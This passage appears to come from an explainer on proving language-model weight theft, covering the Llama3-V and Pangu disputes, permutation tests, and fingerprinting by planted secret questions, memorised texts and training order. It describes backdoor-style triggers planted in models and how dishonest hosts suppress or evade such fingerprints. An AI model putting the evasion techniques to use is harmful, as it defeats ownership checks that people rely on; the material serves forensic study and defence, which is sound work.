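The two projects had the same structure and settings, and much of their code differed only in variable names. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had just introduced. Llama3-V's developers replied that they had taken the tokenizer from an older MiniCPM model. That couldn't be right, because the older model had a different tokenizer file and came out before Llama 3, whose tokenizer the disputed file extends.

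Shared code doesn't prove shared weights, because a developer can reuse the code and train new weights from scratch. The MiniCPM team therefore renamed Llama3-V's parameters and found that the model ran in MiniCPM's software, so the matrices at least had the same shapes. The team then tested Llama3-V on a skill it had no obvious way of learning.

MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had an unannounced ability to read characters that Chinese scribes wrote on bamboo slips between 475 and 221 BC. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the training images itself and had not published them. On 1,000 images of these characters, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time. No other pair of Llama 3-based models in the comparison gave any of the same answers.

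The mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying. MiniCPM misread 194 images and Llama3-V misread 236, including 182 that both misread, so both were right on about 752. They gave the same answer on about 870, so roughly 118 of the matching answers must have been wrong. Two independent models might well misread the same difficult characters, but they would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer this often.

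Both models were built on Llama 3, so finding its weights in both would have shown nothing improper. The ability to read the bamboo characters was much better evidence because it came from MiniCPM's private training data. The models also made identical errors in another unreleased feature, which used a format the MiniCPM team had invented.

A GitHub user suggested that Llama3-V was MiniCPM with random noise added to the weights. The team followed the user's instructions to make a noisy copy, which gave nearly the same results as Llama3-V. An examiner could test this theory further by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Added noise should leave differences with no pattern, whereas fine-tuning usually leaves the repetitive pattern that makes adapters possible.

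The two students apologised on 3 June and said the model was no longer online. According to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project for AI*, they admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) describes the apology as an admission that they failed to credit the Chinese researchers. Neither article reports that they explicitly admitted copying the weights, though the bamboo results are very hard to explain otherwise.

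### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), suggests that Huawei used upcycling. Upcycling means copying the weights of an ordinary model into a larger one that uses only some of its weights for each token, and then continuing training.

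Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. The standard deviation measures how widely a matrix's entries spread around their average. For each of the four types of matrix, the values from all the layers form a curve, so each model has four curves. The researchers rescaled every curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves, which is 1 if the curves have exactly the same shape. If one model had fewer layers, they stretched its curve to the same length as the other's.

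The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, with an average of 0.927. Among the twelve models in the study, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also changed little in known cases of further training. For example, a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen had much the same curves as the smaller model.

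Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). TMTPost (2025) reported that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had used other developers' open-source code and followed the licences. The notice is weak evidence about the weights for the same reason as the shared code in the Llama3-V case. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

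The main objection is that unrelated models can also look alike. A curve has only a few dozen points, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so any two curves that rise steadily will correlate. Suppose one model's standard deviations over four layers are in the ratio 1, 2, 3, 4 and another's are in the ratio 10, 11, 14, 15. Their correlation is 0.98, although they share only a rising trend. The paper's own results show this effect, since the typical score of 0.3 to 0.7 is well above zero. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, only slightly below Pangu's 0.927, which suggests that a similar training recipe may be enough to produce similar curves.

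The method did better in later testing. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) ran it on a benchmark of related and unrelated models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated pairs, it identified 99.2% of the related pairs. At that false-positive rate, someone who compares a suspect model with 70 unrelated models has about an even chance of at least one false match.

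HonestAGI's result was a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it doesn't prove that Pangu was copied. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin" in a February 2026 version of their paper.

### A test with a controlled rate of false alarms

HonestAGI's comparison produces a score but doesn't reliably show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that calculates this probability from the models themselves.

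The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it is designed to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This holds if each developer started training from its own random weights, even if both models learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. The test can therefore detect copied weights but not distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

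It makes use of an arbitrary feature of language models, the order of their hidden units. Each layer contains a block of these units, which are small calculations that run side by side. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them in every layer. In the usual design, the block's output for an input x is

output = Σ dᵢ × σ(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

The sum runs over all the units. Each unit i has two lists of incoming weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and one list of outgoing weights, dᵢ. A dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ is a fixed function. Swapping two units, along with all three of their lists, only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the model gives the same answers, apart from tiny rounding effects.

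A unit's position depends on the random numbers used at the start of training, so there is no reason for unit 500 in one model to resemble unit 500 in an independently trained model. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights slightly but doesn't reorder the units. In a copy, unit 500 will still resemble unit 500 in the original more than it resembles any other unit there.

The test turns this into a probability in four steps:

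1. Calculate a similarity score for the two models as they are, such as the distance between their weights with the sign reversed, so that closer models score higher.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling T times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as large as the original score) / (T + 1).

With T = 99, there are 100 scores, one from the original and 99 from shuffled versions. If no shuffled version scores as high as the original, p = (1 + 0) / 100 = 0.01. If 30 do, p = (1 + 30) / 100 = 0.31, which is no evidence of copying.

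The result is a p-value, the probability of a score ranking at least this high if the models are independent. In that case, the original order is no more special than any shuffled one, so the original score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places and comes first 1% of the time. An examiner who accuses only when p is 0.01 will therefore wrongly accuse about 1% of independent pairs. This is true whatever the models' training data and however poorly the score measures similarity, although a poor measure will miss more copies.

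The guarantee holds only if training treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. It would fail, for example, if the learning rate depended on a unit's position. Only one of the two models has to meet this condition, so an owner who knows how its own model was made can rely on a low p-value without trusting what the suspect model's developer says.

With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, and reaching 0.0001 takes 9,999 shuffles. Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version, which matches the two models' hidden units one to one by similarity and checks whether matched units are in the same positions. If the models are independent, the matching is random, and a standard formula gives the probability of any amount of agreement. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

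### Results on related and unrelated models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models that have the Llama 7B architecture and whose origins are public. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 are independent. The weight tests gave very low p-values for all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | p from 99 shuffles | p from matching units |
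|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10^(−307) |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | below 10^(−307) |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | below 10^(−307) |

Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, is the most impressive case because the further training used 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training. A thief would have to spend a great deal on further training to erase the relationship, and would then have less reason to steal the model.

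To check for false alarms in the hardest case, the researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values, ranging from 0.027 to 0.93. One was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

Comparing what the models wrote was much less reliable. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the unrelated first-generation Llama than to Code Llama's.

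Zhu and colleagues also used the matching test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect results on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, using another method of comparing weight matrices that takes under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The method could still make mistakes on other pairs. If the 90 unrelated pairs were independent trials, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time.

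### Copies in disguise

A thief who knows about the permutation test can defeat it by shuffling the stolen model's hidden units. The model works as before, but its units are no longer in the same order as the original's, so it looks independent.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that ignores position. Each unit has two lists of incoming weights, g and u, and a thief who moves one must move the other to keep the model working. The examiner runs the same text through both models and pairs up their units twice, once by the values the g lists produce and once by the values the u lists produce. Both pairings should reveal the same reordering if one model is a copy, but should be unrelated if the models are independent.

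This version of the test no longer has a mathematical guarantee. On the 141 independent pairs, though, its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, and for every related pair they were practically zero. To simulate a determined thief, the researchers took Vicuna 1.5 and replaced one layer's block of hidden units with a new block twice as wide, which they trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test detected the connection with Llama 2 every time. They call this adversary only "somewhat strong", since nobody can list every possible way to disguise a copy.

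Shuffling isn't the only disguise. A thief can also apply a rotation to the numbers that pass between layers, which mixes them together, and undo it wherever the model uses them. Zhang and Goldstein look for such changes in the embeddings, the table that gives each token its own list of numbers. They calculate the rotation that best aligns the two models' tables, and then the simple reordering that comes closest to that rotation. The agreement between the two is a number c, which can't exceed the length n of each token's list. The p-value is approximately

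p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is the number of possible reorderings. It corrects for the method's search through all of them for the best one.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has n = 896. They threw away its embeddings, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens c was 94.5, which is not significant, because the formula gives a value below 1 only when c exceeds about 102. By the end c had risen to 325.9, which gives p ≈ 10^(−20,806).

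These tiny values come from comparing so many numbers at once. They shouldn't be taken literally, since the calculation leaves out a small correction and assumes that unrelated models are aligned completely at random. They also measure only the risk of coincidence, and a mislabelled file or a bug in the examiner's program is far more likely than one in 10^(20,806).

Adding noise does little to hide that a model was copied. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embeddings to Llama 3.2 3B, its MMLU score fell from 54% to 26%, about the level of guessing, but c remained above 99% of its maximum. They acknowledge that their method may still miss copies disguised by some combinations of other changes.

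### Models with a changed shape

A thief can also add layers, remove parts of the model or merge it with another. A simple matrix-by-matrix comparison then fails because the two models' matrices no longer match in number or size.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, compare models by their activity instead of their weights. Their Functional Network Fingerprint borrows a method from brain imaging. They feed ten Wikipedia passages to both models and record a layer's outputs for each token. Independent component analysis, a statistical method, finds 64 groups of outputs in each model that tend to rise and fall together. The average activity of each group forms a curve along the text. The researchers compare every curve from one model with every curve from the other by rank correlation, which measures whether they rise and fall at the same places. The fingerprint score is the highest correlation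 after averaging over the ten passages. Because the curves follow the text, the two models can have different sizes.

| Models compared | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | SOLAR reuses Mistral's layers and has 48 instead of 32 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat and four pruned versions | Half the weights removed | 0.50–0.95 |
| EvoLLM-JP-7B and three other models | Merged from all three | 0.84–0.96 |
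| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Two generations of one series | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Two sizes in one series | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | Unrelated | 0.17 |

Liu and colleagues regard scores above 0.5 as strong. By that standard, the method recognised SOLAR, which an older technique, REEF, scored at only 0.32. But two Qwen models of different sizes, which Alibaba presumably trained separately, scored almost as high as SOLAR and Mistral. Similar data and training methods can evidently produce similar activity without copied weights. The method also raises the scores of unrelated models by picking the best of 4,096 comparisons. The paper gives no error rates, so a score of 0.57 justifies a closer look but isn't evidence of copying.

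Tests on the weights can show which layers of one model came from another, even when the copy has a different shape. A shared training recipe would not produce such a match. Zhang and Goldstein compared SOLAR and Mistral layer by layer and found that SOLAR consists of Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's developers had said. Zhu and colleagues worked out which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

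### Two honest companies with the same base

All these tests check whether two models have a common origin, which is usually not what the owner of a fine-tuned model needs to know.

If two companies separately fine-tune the same base model, the resulting models' weights are not independent, and a good test will correctly detect a relationship. For the two Llama adapters described earlier, which leave 92% of the weights identical, the p-value would be practically zero, but it would not show whether theft occurred.

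Zhu and colleagues counted any two descendants of Llama 2 as a related pair, including many that different organisations had made without copying from each other. Their tests flagged all of these pairs. They say their method can't distinguish two models with a common ancestor from a model and its direct copy. Zhang and Goldstein report a similar limit in their method, which can't tell which of several related models are closest.

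The value of such a test therefore depends on what the suspect's developer claims. Huawei said that it had trained Pangu from scratch, so convincing proof that Pangu shared any weights with Qwen would have contradicted that claim. If a small company openly builds on Llama, proof that its model descends from Llama only confirms what the company has already said. If Composer 2.5's weights were stolen, a match between the suspect and Kimi K2.5 would be equally uninformative.

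### Comparing the changes from the base

The natural remedy is to subtract the base model and compare only what each company added. Let W₀ be the base model's weights, W₁ the owner's and W₂ the suspect's. The changes are

Δ₁ = W₁ − W₀ and Δ₂ = W₂ − W₀

An examiner can compare them by cosine similarity:

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = (Δ₁·Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| × |Δ₂|)

The vertical bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if the changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

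A made-up model with four weights shows the difference this makes. The copy is the owner's model after a little more training, and the rival's model is an independent fine-tune of the same base.

| Model | Weights | Change from the base | Cosine with the owner, all weights | Cosine with the owner, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 3.0 | none | | |
| Owner | 1.1, −2.2, 0.5, 3.1 | 0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.1 | | |
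| Copy | 1.1, −2.2, 0.6, 3.1 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.93 |
| Honest rival | 1.1, −1.9, 0.3, 3.1 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.997 | 0 |

With all the weights included, both models look almost identical to the owner's. Once the base is gone, the copy stands out clearly.

Further training by the thief weakens the signal only gradually. If that training adds a change t times as large as the owner's and in an unrelated direction, the cosine falls to 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.71 for t = 1 and 0.32 for t = 3.

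An examiner comparing adapters should compare the products BA, not the matrices B and A separately. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so a thief could rewrite both matrices without changing the model. The thief could also shuffle or rotate the complete model, so the examiner must first undo any such change by aligning the suspect model with the public base.

### Why independent changes may agree

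Honest companies' changes to a model's weights aren't random, so an owner who accuses someone of copying because two sets of changes are more similar than chance would predict could be badly wrong. The query matrix in the Llama example has about 16.8 million entries, and the cosine between two random changes to a matrix of that size would typically be about 0.0002 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.01 is about 40 times that, so it would be suspicious if independent changes were random.

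Both companies start from the same weights, and training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. If both teach the model to answer customers politely, or use the same public dataset, many of these adjustments will be similar. Zhang and Goldstein trained models on the same data from different random starting weights and found no significant match between their embeddings. The result is reassuring for models trained from scratch, but it doesn't apply to companies that start from the same base model.

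Ordinary technical choices can also make the two companies' weight changes agree. Many training programs shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which adds the same component to both sets of changes. If both companies store their models at 8 bits per weight and the examiner subtracts a 16-bit base, each difference also includes the same error from rounding the base. Where fine-tuning has barely moved the weights, that error could account for most of the apparent change.

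The examiner might also subtract the wrong base. Llemma, for example, comes from Code Llama, which comes from Llama 2. If two companies each fine-tune Code Llama and the examiner subtracts Llama 2, both sets of changes will contain everything Meta did to turn Llama 2 into Code Llama. One model will then look copied from the other even if neither company stole anything. The right model to subtract is the most recent public ancestor the two models share, which may be hard to identify if the suspect's developer doesn't cooperate.

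Independently trained adapters should be less likely to resemble each other by accident than fully fine-tuned models. Training usually starts from a random A, so early on the adapter can only change the model in the few directions that A allows. If A stayed close to its starting values, two rank-16 adapters trained on the same data would have an average cosine of only about 16/4,096, or 0.4%, in a matrix 4,096 columns wide. Training also changes A, so the figure could be higher. If both companies leave the random seed, the number that determines all the "random" values, at the same default, their adapters would start with an identical A and this protection would be lost.

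### Controls for a fair comparison

The permutation test doesn't work on the changes, where it would mean shuffling the units in Δ₁ and seeing whether the cosine falls. Both models inherited the order of their units from the base, and training tends to alter some units more than others, or in particular directions. The changes in two models fine-tuned independently could therefore agree unit by unit. Shuffling would destroy that agreement just as it would for a copy, so the test would again detect the shared base.

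The examiner needs controls instead, which are models that are known to be independent adaptations of the same base. Some may be available publicly. The examiner can make others by fine-tuning the base on similar tasks, with different data, seeds and settings. The cosine between each control and the owner's model shows how much agreement is normal without copying. If there are m controls, the evidence against the suspect can be expressed much as before:

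p = (1 + number of controls at least as similar to the owner's model as the suspect is) / (m + 1)

With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls. Training 99 adapters for a model with 8 billion weights may be affordable in a serious dispute, but training 99 versions of Composer would not be.

The calculation is valid only if an innocent suspect could just as well have been one of the controls. In a dispute between two makers of legal software, medical models would be poor controls because they would make the suspect look unusually similar to the owner's model. The fairest controls would be trained with the public datasets and training program that the suspect's developer says it used. If that developer publishes its training recipe, the examiner can follow it and check whether the resulting model is as similar to the owner's model as the suspect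 is.

The error rates from the published tests don't apply to the comparison of changes. Zhu and colleagues score a test as correct when it links two separate adaptations of Llama 2, whereas here that link would be a false accusation. Zhang and Goldstein also treat all descendants of one model as related. Even a perfect result in either study doesn't show how often this comparison would lead an examiner to accuse an innocent company. Until someone measures that rate on many independent adaptations of the same base, each examiner has to estimate it from the controls in their own case.

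Even a very high cosine doesn't show who copied from whom, because it is the same in both directions. The changes themselves may hint at the order. In the four-weight example, the copy contains the owner's entire change plus a small addition, which suggests that the owner's model came first. Signed and dated checkpoints from the owner's training run would be stronger evidence. None of this proves theft, since the two companies could have bought the same private model from a third, or one could have obtained the other's files legitimately.

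These methods all require the suspect model's weights. Llama3-V and Pangu were available to download, but a thief who sells access to a model online can keep the files private. The owner must then rely on the service's answers or persuade a court to order the thief to disclose the files.

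## Showing theft by questioning a model

When a thief offers a stolen model only as an online service, the owner has to send it questions as any other customer would and look for signs of its own model in the answers. Unrelated models can give similar answers, so the owner needs questions that only a copy of its model would answer in a particular way.

### Miqu, the leaked model with a watermark

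Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. It came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and users began to guess who had made it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2.

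Users had already found clues that the model came from Mistral. Its page specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some people read "Miqu" as short for "Mistral quantized". *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a page by a user who converted the files, reports that the model predicted ordinary text about as well as Llama 2 70B and much better than Code Llama 70B. The user concluded that it behaved like a fine-tuned Llama 2, and was right about the base. But any company could have fine-tuned Llama 2 and adopted Mistral's prompt format, so the clues didn't prove that the model was Mistral's.

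Mensch didn't say what the watermark consisted of or whether Mistral had checked for it, so it is unclear what part it played. He knew that the leak came from a customer's employee, which would fit a watermark that differs between customers, but Mistral may have found out another way. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's page, one user asked whether quantisation had removed the watermark. Another replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised.

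Mistral never had to prove that the leaked model was its own. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch didn't ask for the model's removal and only joked that the uploader might credit Mistral. If the other side denies the theft, the owner needs a mark that it can demonstrate to others.

### Secret questions with planted answers

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) showed how to plant such a mark in a model that generates text:

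1. The owner makes up questions that no ordinary user would ask. The paper used ten strings that mix classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens.
2. The owner chooses an answer that has nothing to do with the questions. In the paper it was always the Japanese word for "hedgehog".
3. The owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs, along with five ordinary examples for each pair so that the model keeps answering normally. For a model with 13 billion weights, this took less than a minute on one GPU.
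4. The owner keeps the questions private and later puts them to the suspect model.

Suppose an unrelated model would match each of ten planted answers by chance one time in a thousand. There are 120 ways to choose three questions out of ten, so the probability of three or more matches is about

120 × 0.001³ × 0.999⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10^(−7)

or 1 in 8 million. (Four or more matches are so unlikely that they hardly change the result.)

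This calculation assumes that the ten matches are independent, meaning that one accidental match doesn't make another more likely. The original design makes this doubtful because all ten questions have the same answer. An unrelated model that tended to answer "hedgehog" to any mixture of Chinese and Japanese characters would match all ten. At the extreme, if the questions always matched or failed together, the probability of three or more matches would be 1 in 1,000. Giving each question a different answer would make the assumption more reasonable, and the examiner can test the assumption by putting the same questions to many unrelated models.

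Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. An examiner may ask each question several times because a service's answers vary. If the examiner asks 20 times and counts a question as matched when any of the 20 answers fits, the chance of an accidental match rises to about 2% per question, and the chance of three or more rises to 1 in 1,200. The examiner should therefore fix the number of attempts beforehand.

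The paper describes one version that needs only the suspect model's answers and another that needs its weights. In the answers-only version, the researchers marked four models and fine-tuned each separately on three other datasets. All the planted answers survived in 11 of the 12 cases, and 75% survived in the other. Average scores on 24 ordinary tests didn't fall. Training the mark into an adapter harmed the model less on one test than full fine-tuning did, but later training erased the mark more easily, which is a drawback for owners who keep their whole product in an adapter.

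### Thousands of fingerprints in one model

An owner with only ten secret questions can soon run out, because once a question has been used to prove a theft, other thieves may learn it and block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore planted up to 24,576 question-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

Their questions are ordinary English sentences, so a host can't easily recognise them. Each answer is a plausible word that the model wouldn't normally produce. To find one, the researchers sort the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones until those skipped add up to at least 80%, and pick one of the next three at random. Suppose a model continues "The sky over the harbour turned" with "orange" 50% of the time, "red" 20% and "grey" 12%. Those three add up to 82%, so the planted answer might be "gold" if it is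 among the next three words.

The model has to change less to learn such answers because they are already plausible. The researchers also pulled the weights back towards their original values during training and mixed in ordinary text. The model's test scores held up even with 24,576 fingerprints, whereas with an older design that used random answers to English questions, they dropped noticeably beyond 256.

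Further training erases some of the fingerprints but usually leaves enough to show theft. After Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1,024 fingerprints on the instruction dataset Alpaca, it still gave 77% of the planted answers. With 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived. Checking the fingerprints requires only the service's answers. The researchers also describe ways to counter merging, in which a thief blends a stolen model's weights with those of another model.

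The random choice of answers has a second advantage, which is a limit on false accusations. If the owner asks M questions, picked each answer at random from k candidates, and claims the model only when more than m answers match, the probability of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With 100 questions, three candidates for each answer and a threshold of 60, this limit is about 7 × 10^(−7), or 1 in 1.5 million. It doesn't depend on how the suspect model works, because the randomness comes from the owner's choices. It holds even for a rival model that tends to favour the same unusual words, since that tendency doesn't reveal which of the three candidates the owner picked. The independence assumption is also safe, since the owner makes each choice separately.

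A model's owner can find out which recipient leaked a copy by putting a different set of fingerprints in each one. If no two copies shared a fingerprint, several recipients could compare their models' answers and avoid any question on which the models disagree. Nasery and colleagues instead assign each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of recipients will have some in common. The owner counts how many of each copy's fingerprints the suspect model reveals, and the copy with the highest count is the likely source. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three recipients working together, the method almost always identified one of the three when the owner used more than 2,048 fingerprints, about 500 per copy. Such a scheme would have suited Mistral, which had given a private model to several customers.

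### Memorised text instead of fixed answers

A thief can look for fixed answers and try to suppress them. Two later methods, both from groups led by Zhenhua Xu and Meng Han at Zhejiang University, test for traces of text that the model has memorised.

Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, fine-tune the model on 100 ordinary news texts. A model that has memorised a text gives it a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, in which other words replace about 30% of the tokens. Some texts are simply more natural than their altered versions, so the method also makes the comparison on a reference model that learned 1,000 different texts from the same source. The score for a text x is

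score = [log p_S(x) − average log p_S(x′)] − [log p_R(x) − average log p_R(x′)]

p_S is the probability that the suspect model gives to a text, p_R is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and x′ stands for the altered versions. If the suspect's log-probability is −40 for the original and averages −52 for the altered versions, its gap is 12. If the reference model's figures are −50 and −55, its gap is 5, and the score is 12 − 5 = 7. The examiner then sets a threshold that only 5% of new texts from the same source exceed, and counts how many of the planted texts exceed it.

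In a freshly marked model, 97% to 100% of the planted texts gave the expected result. The researchers planted the texts by training an adapter, which suggests that the method can work for owners who use adapters. Texts from the XSum news collection barely changed the models' test scores, while those from AG News lowered them somewhat. The main disadvantage is that the examiner needs the probabilities of individual tokens, and a thief's service may return only text.

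Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *KinGuard*. They invented two families with six members, gave each person an occupation, character traits and habits, and wrote more than 300 short stories about them. The owner marks a model by training it further on these stories. To check a suspect model, the examiner gives it the first half of each story and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half. The examiner does the same with texts that the owner never planted.

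KinGuard's score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted story gets a closer match than a randomly chosen control text. Guessing would score 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. All three marked models scored 100%. They also did slightly better than the originals on ordinary tests, so the stories caused no obvious harm.

The two papers also retested older fingerprints, and methods that depend on fixed answers did poorly. The table shows the range of scores after the researchers fine-tuned each marked model on three datasets in turn. Chain & Hash is a 2024 method that uses a hash function to assign the planted answers.

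| Method | Score expected by chance | Llama 2 7B after more tuning | Llama 3 8B after more tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | near 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | near 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EverTracer, XSum texts | 5% | 96–98% | 91–96% |
| EverTracer, AG News texts | 5% | 76–79% | 19–38% |
| KinGuard | about 50% | 62–98% | 73–81% |

The 0% results for Instructional Fingerprinting contradict the original paper, which reported complete survival on Llama 2 7B. The method did better on other models in the retests, reaching 100% on Mistral 7B with two of the three datasets. Its durability evidently depends heavily on the model and on details of the training, so owners should test a fingerprint on their own model before relying on it.

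The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, because the score expected without a fingerprint differs widely between methods. KinGuard's 62% is only 7 points above the 55% of an unmarked model, so it would be weak evidence unless the examiner used many stories. EverTracer's 19% is stronger evidence despite being lower, because 19 of 100 planted texts exceeded a threshold that about five should exceed by chance. If the texts are independent, the probability of 19 or more doing so by chance is roughly 1 in 2 million.

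Merging did little damage to the marks left by the two newer methods. EverTracer still detected its mark when the marked model contributed only a tenth of the mixture, and KinGuard stayed near 100% at every ratio tested. Compression weakened EverTracer's mark more. In tests on a marked Llama 2, the researchers used four methods to remove 5% or 20% of the weights. Between 13% and 27% of the planted texts remained detectable after three of them, and 72% after the fourth, which does the least harm to the model's knowledge. Instructional Fingerprinting fell to zero in all four cases. Neither paper reports results for quantisation, the kind of compression used on Miqu, and KinGuard has no published results for any compressed copy.

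### Hosts that try to hide a fingerprint

Ordinary fine-tuning may damage a fingerprint by accident, but a thief who expects one can also try to evade it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting methods against a dishonest host. They assumed that the host has the stolen weights and knows how the method works but doesn't know its secrets. They also assumed that the host has no other model of the same quality, since otherwise it wouldn't need the stolen one.

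For eight of the ten methods, no fingerprint question produced a recognised answer, while the service remained useful to its customers. The eight include Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and the large-scale scheme that Nasery had helped develop. For the other two methods, 94% and 65% of the questions failed.

The researchers trace these failures to four weaknesses. Many methods require an exact answer, so a small change can spoil the match. Models also tend to be unusually confident about the answers they have memorised. Some secret questions look so strange that a host can recognise them. Finally, a statistical mark can show up in ordinary answers, and a host may be able to learn it from them. Accepting approximate answers helps with the first weakness but makes accidental matches more likely.

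Adding more secrets doesn't solve these problems if they all share the same weakness. The results mean that a failed test is poor evidence of innocence, because a clean model and a well-disguised copy would both fail to give the planted answers. A successful test is still good evidence of copying, and many thieves will take no precautions against one, either because they don't know about the fingerprint or because they just want to publish the files, as Miqu Dev did.

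Marks that don't depend on a fixed answer seem to be the most promising response. One technique for exposing memorised answers revealed all of the Instructional Fingerprinting marks and half of the Chain & Hash marks, but did not work on KinGuard. However, KinGuard's developers didn't test it against all the attacks in the 2025 study. That study covered only methods that work from text alone, so it left out EverTracer.

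The method with the lowest failure rate in the study, 65%, puts a statistical pattern into answers on certain subjects. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which first appeared a few months before the study, reports much better results for this type of mark. Its fingerprint survived further tuning, pruning, quantisation and paraphrased answers on all three models tested. The two results could both be right, because an attack designed for one mark can succeed where general attacks fail. Researchers are still looking for ways around planted secrets, as in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), so an owner shouldn't expect any current method to stay reliable for years.

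### The order of the training data

An owner who never planted a fingerprint may still be able to use the order of the model's training data as one. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) rely on the fact that a language model memorizes recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so the order is random and an unrelated model should not reflect it.

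The owner needs a record of which example came when. The examiner measures how probable the suspect model finds each example, ranks the examples by that probability and compares the ranking with the training order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of examples and d is the difference between an example's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

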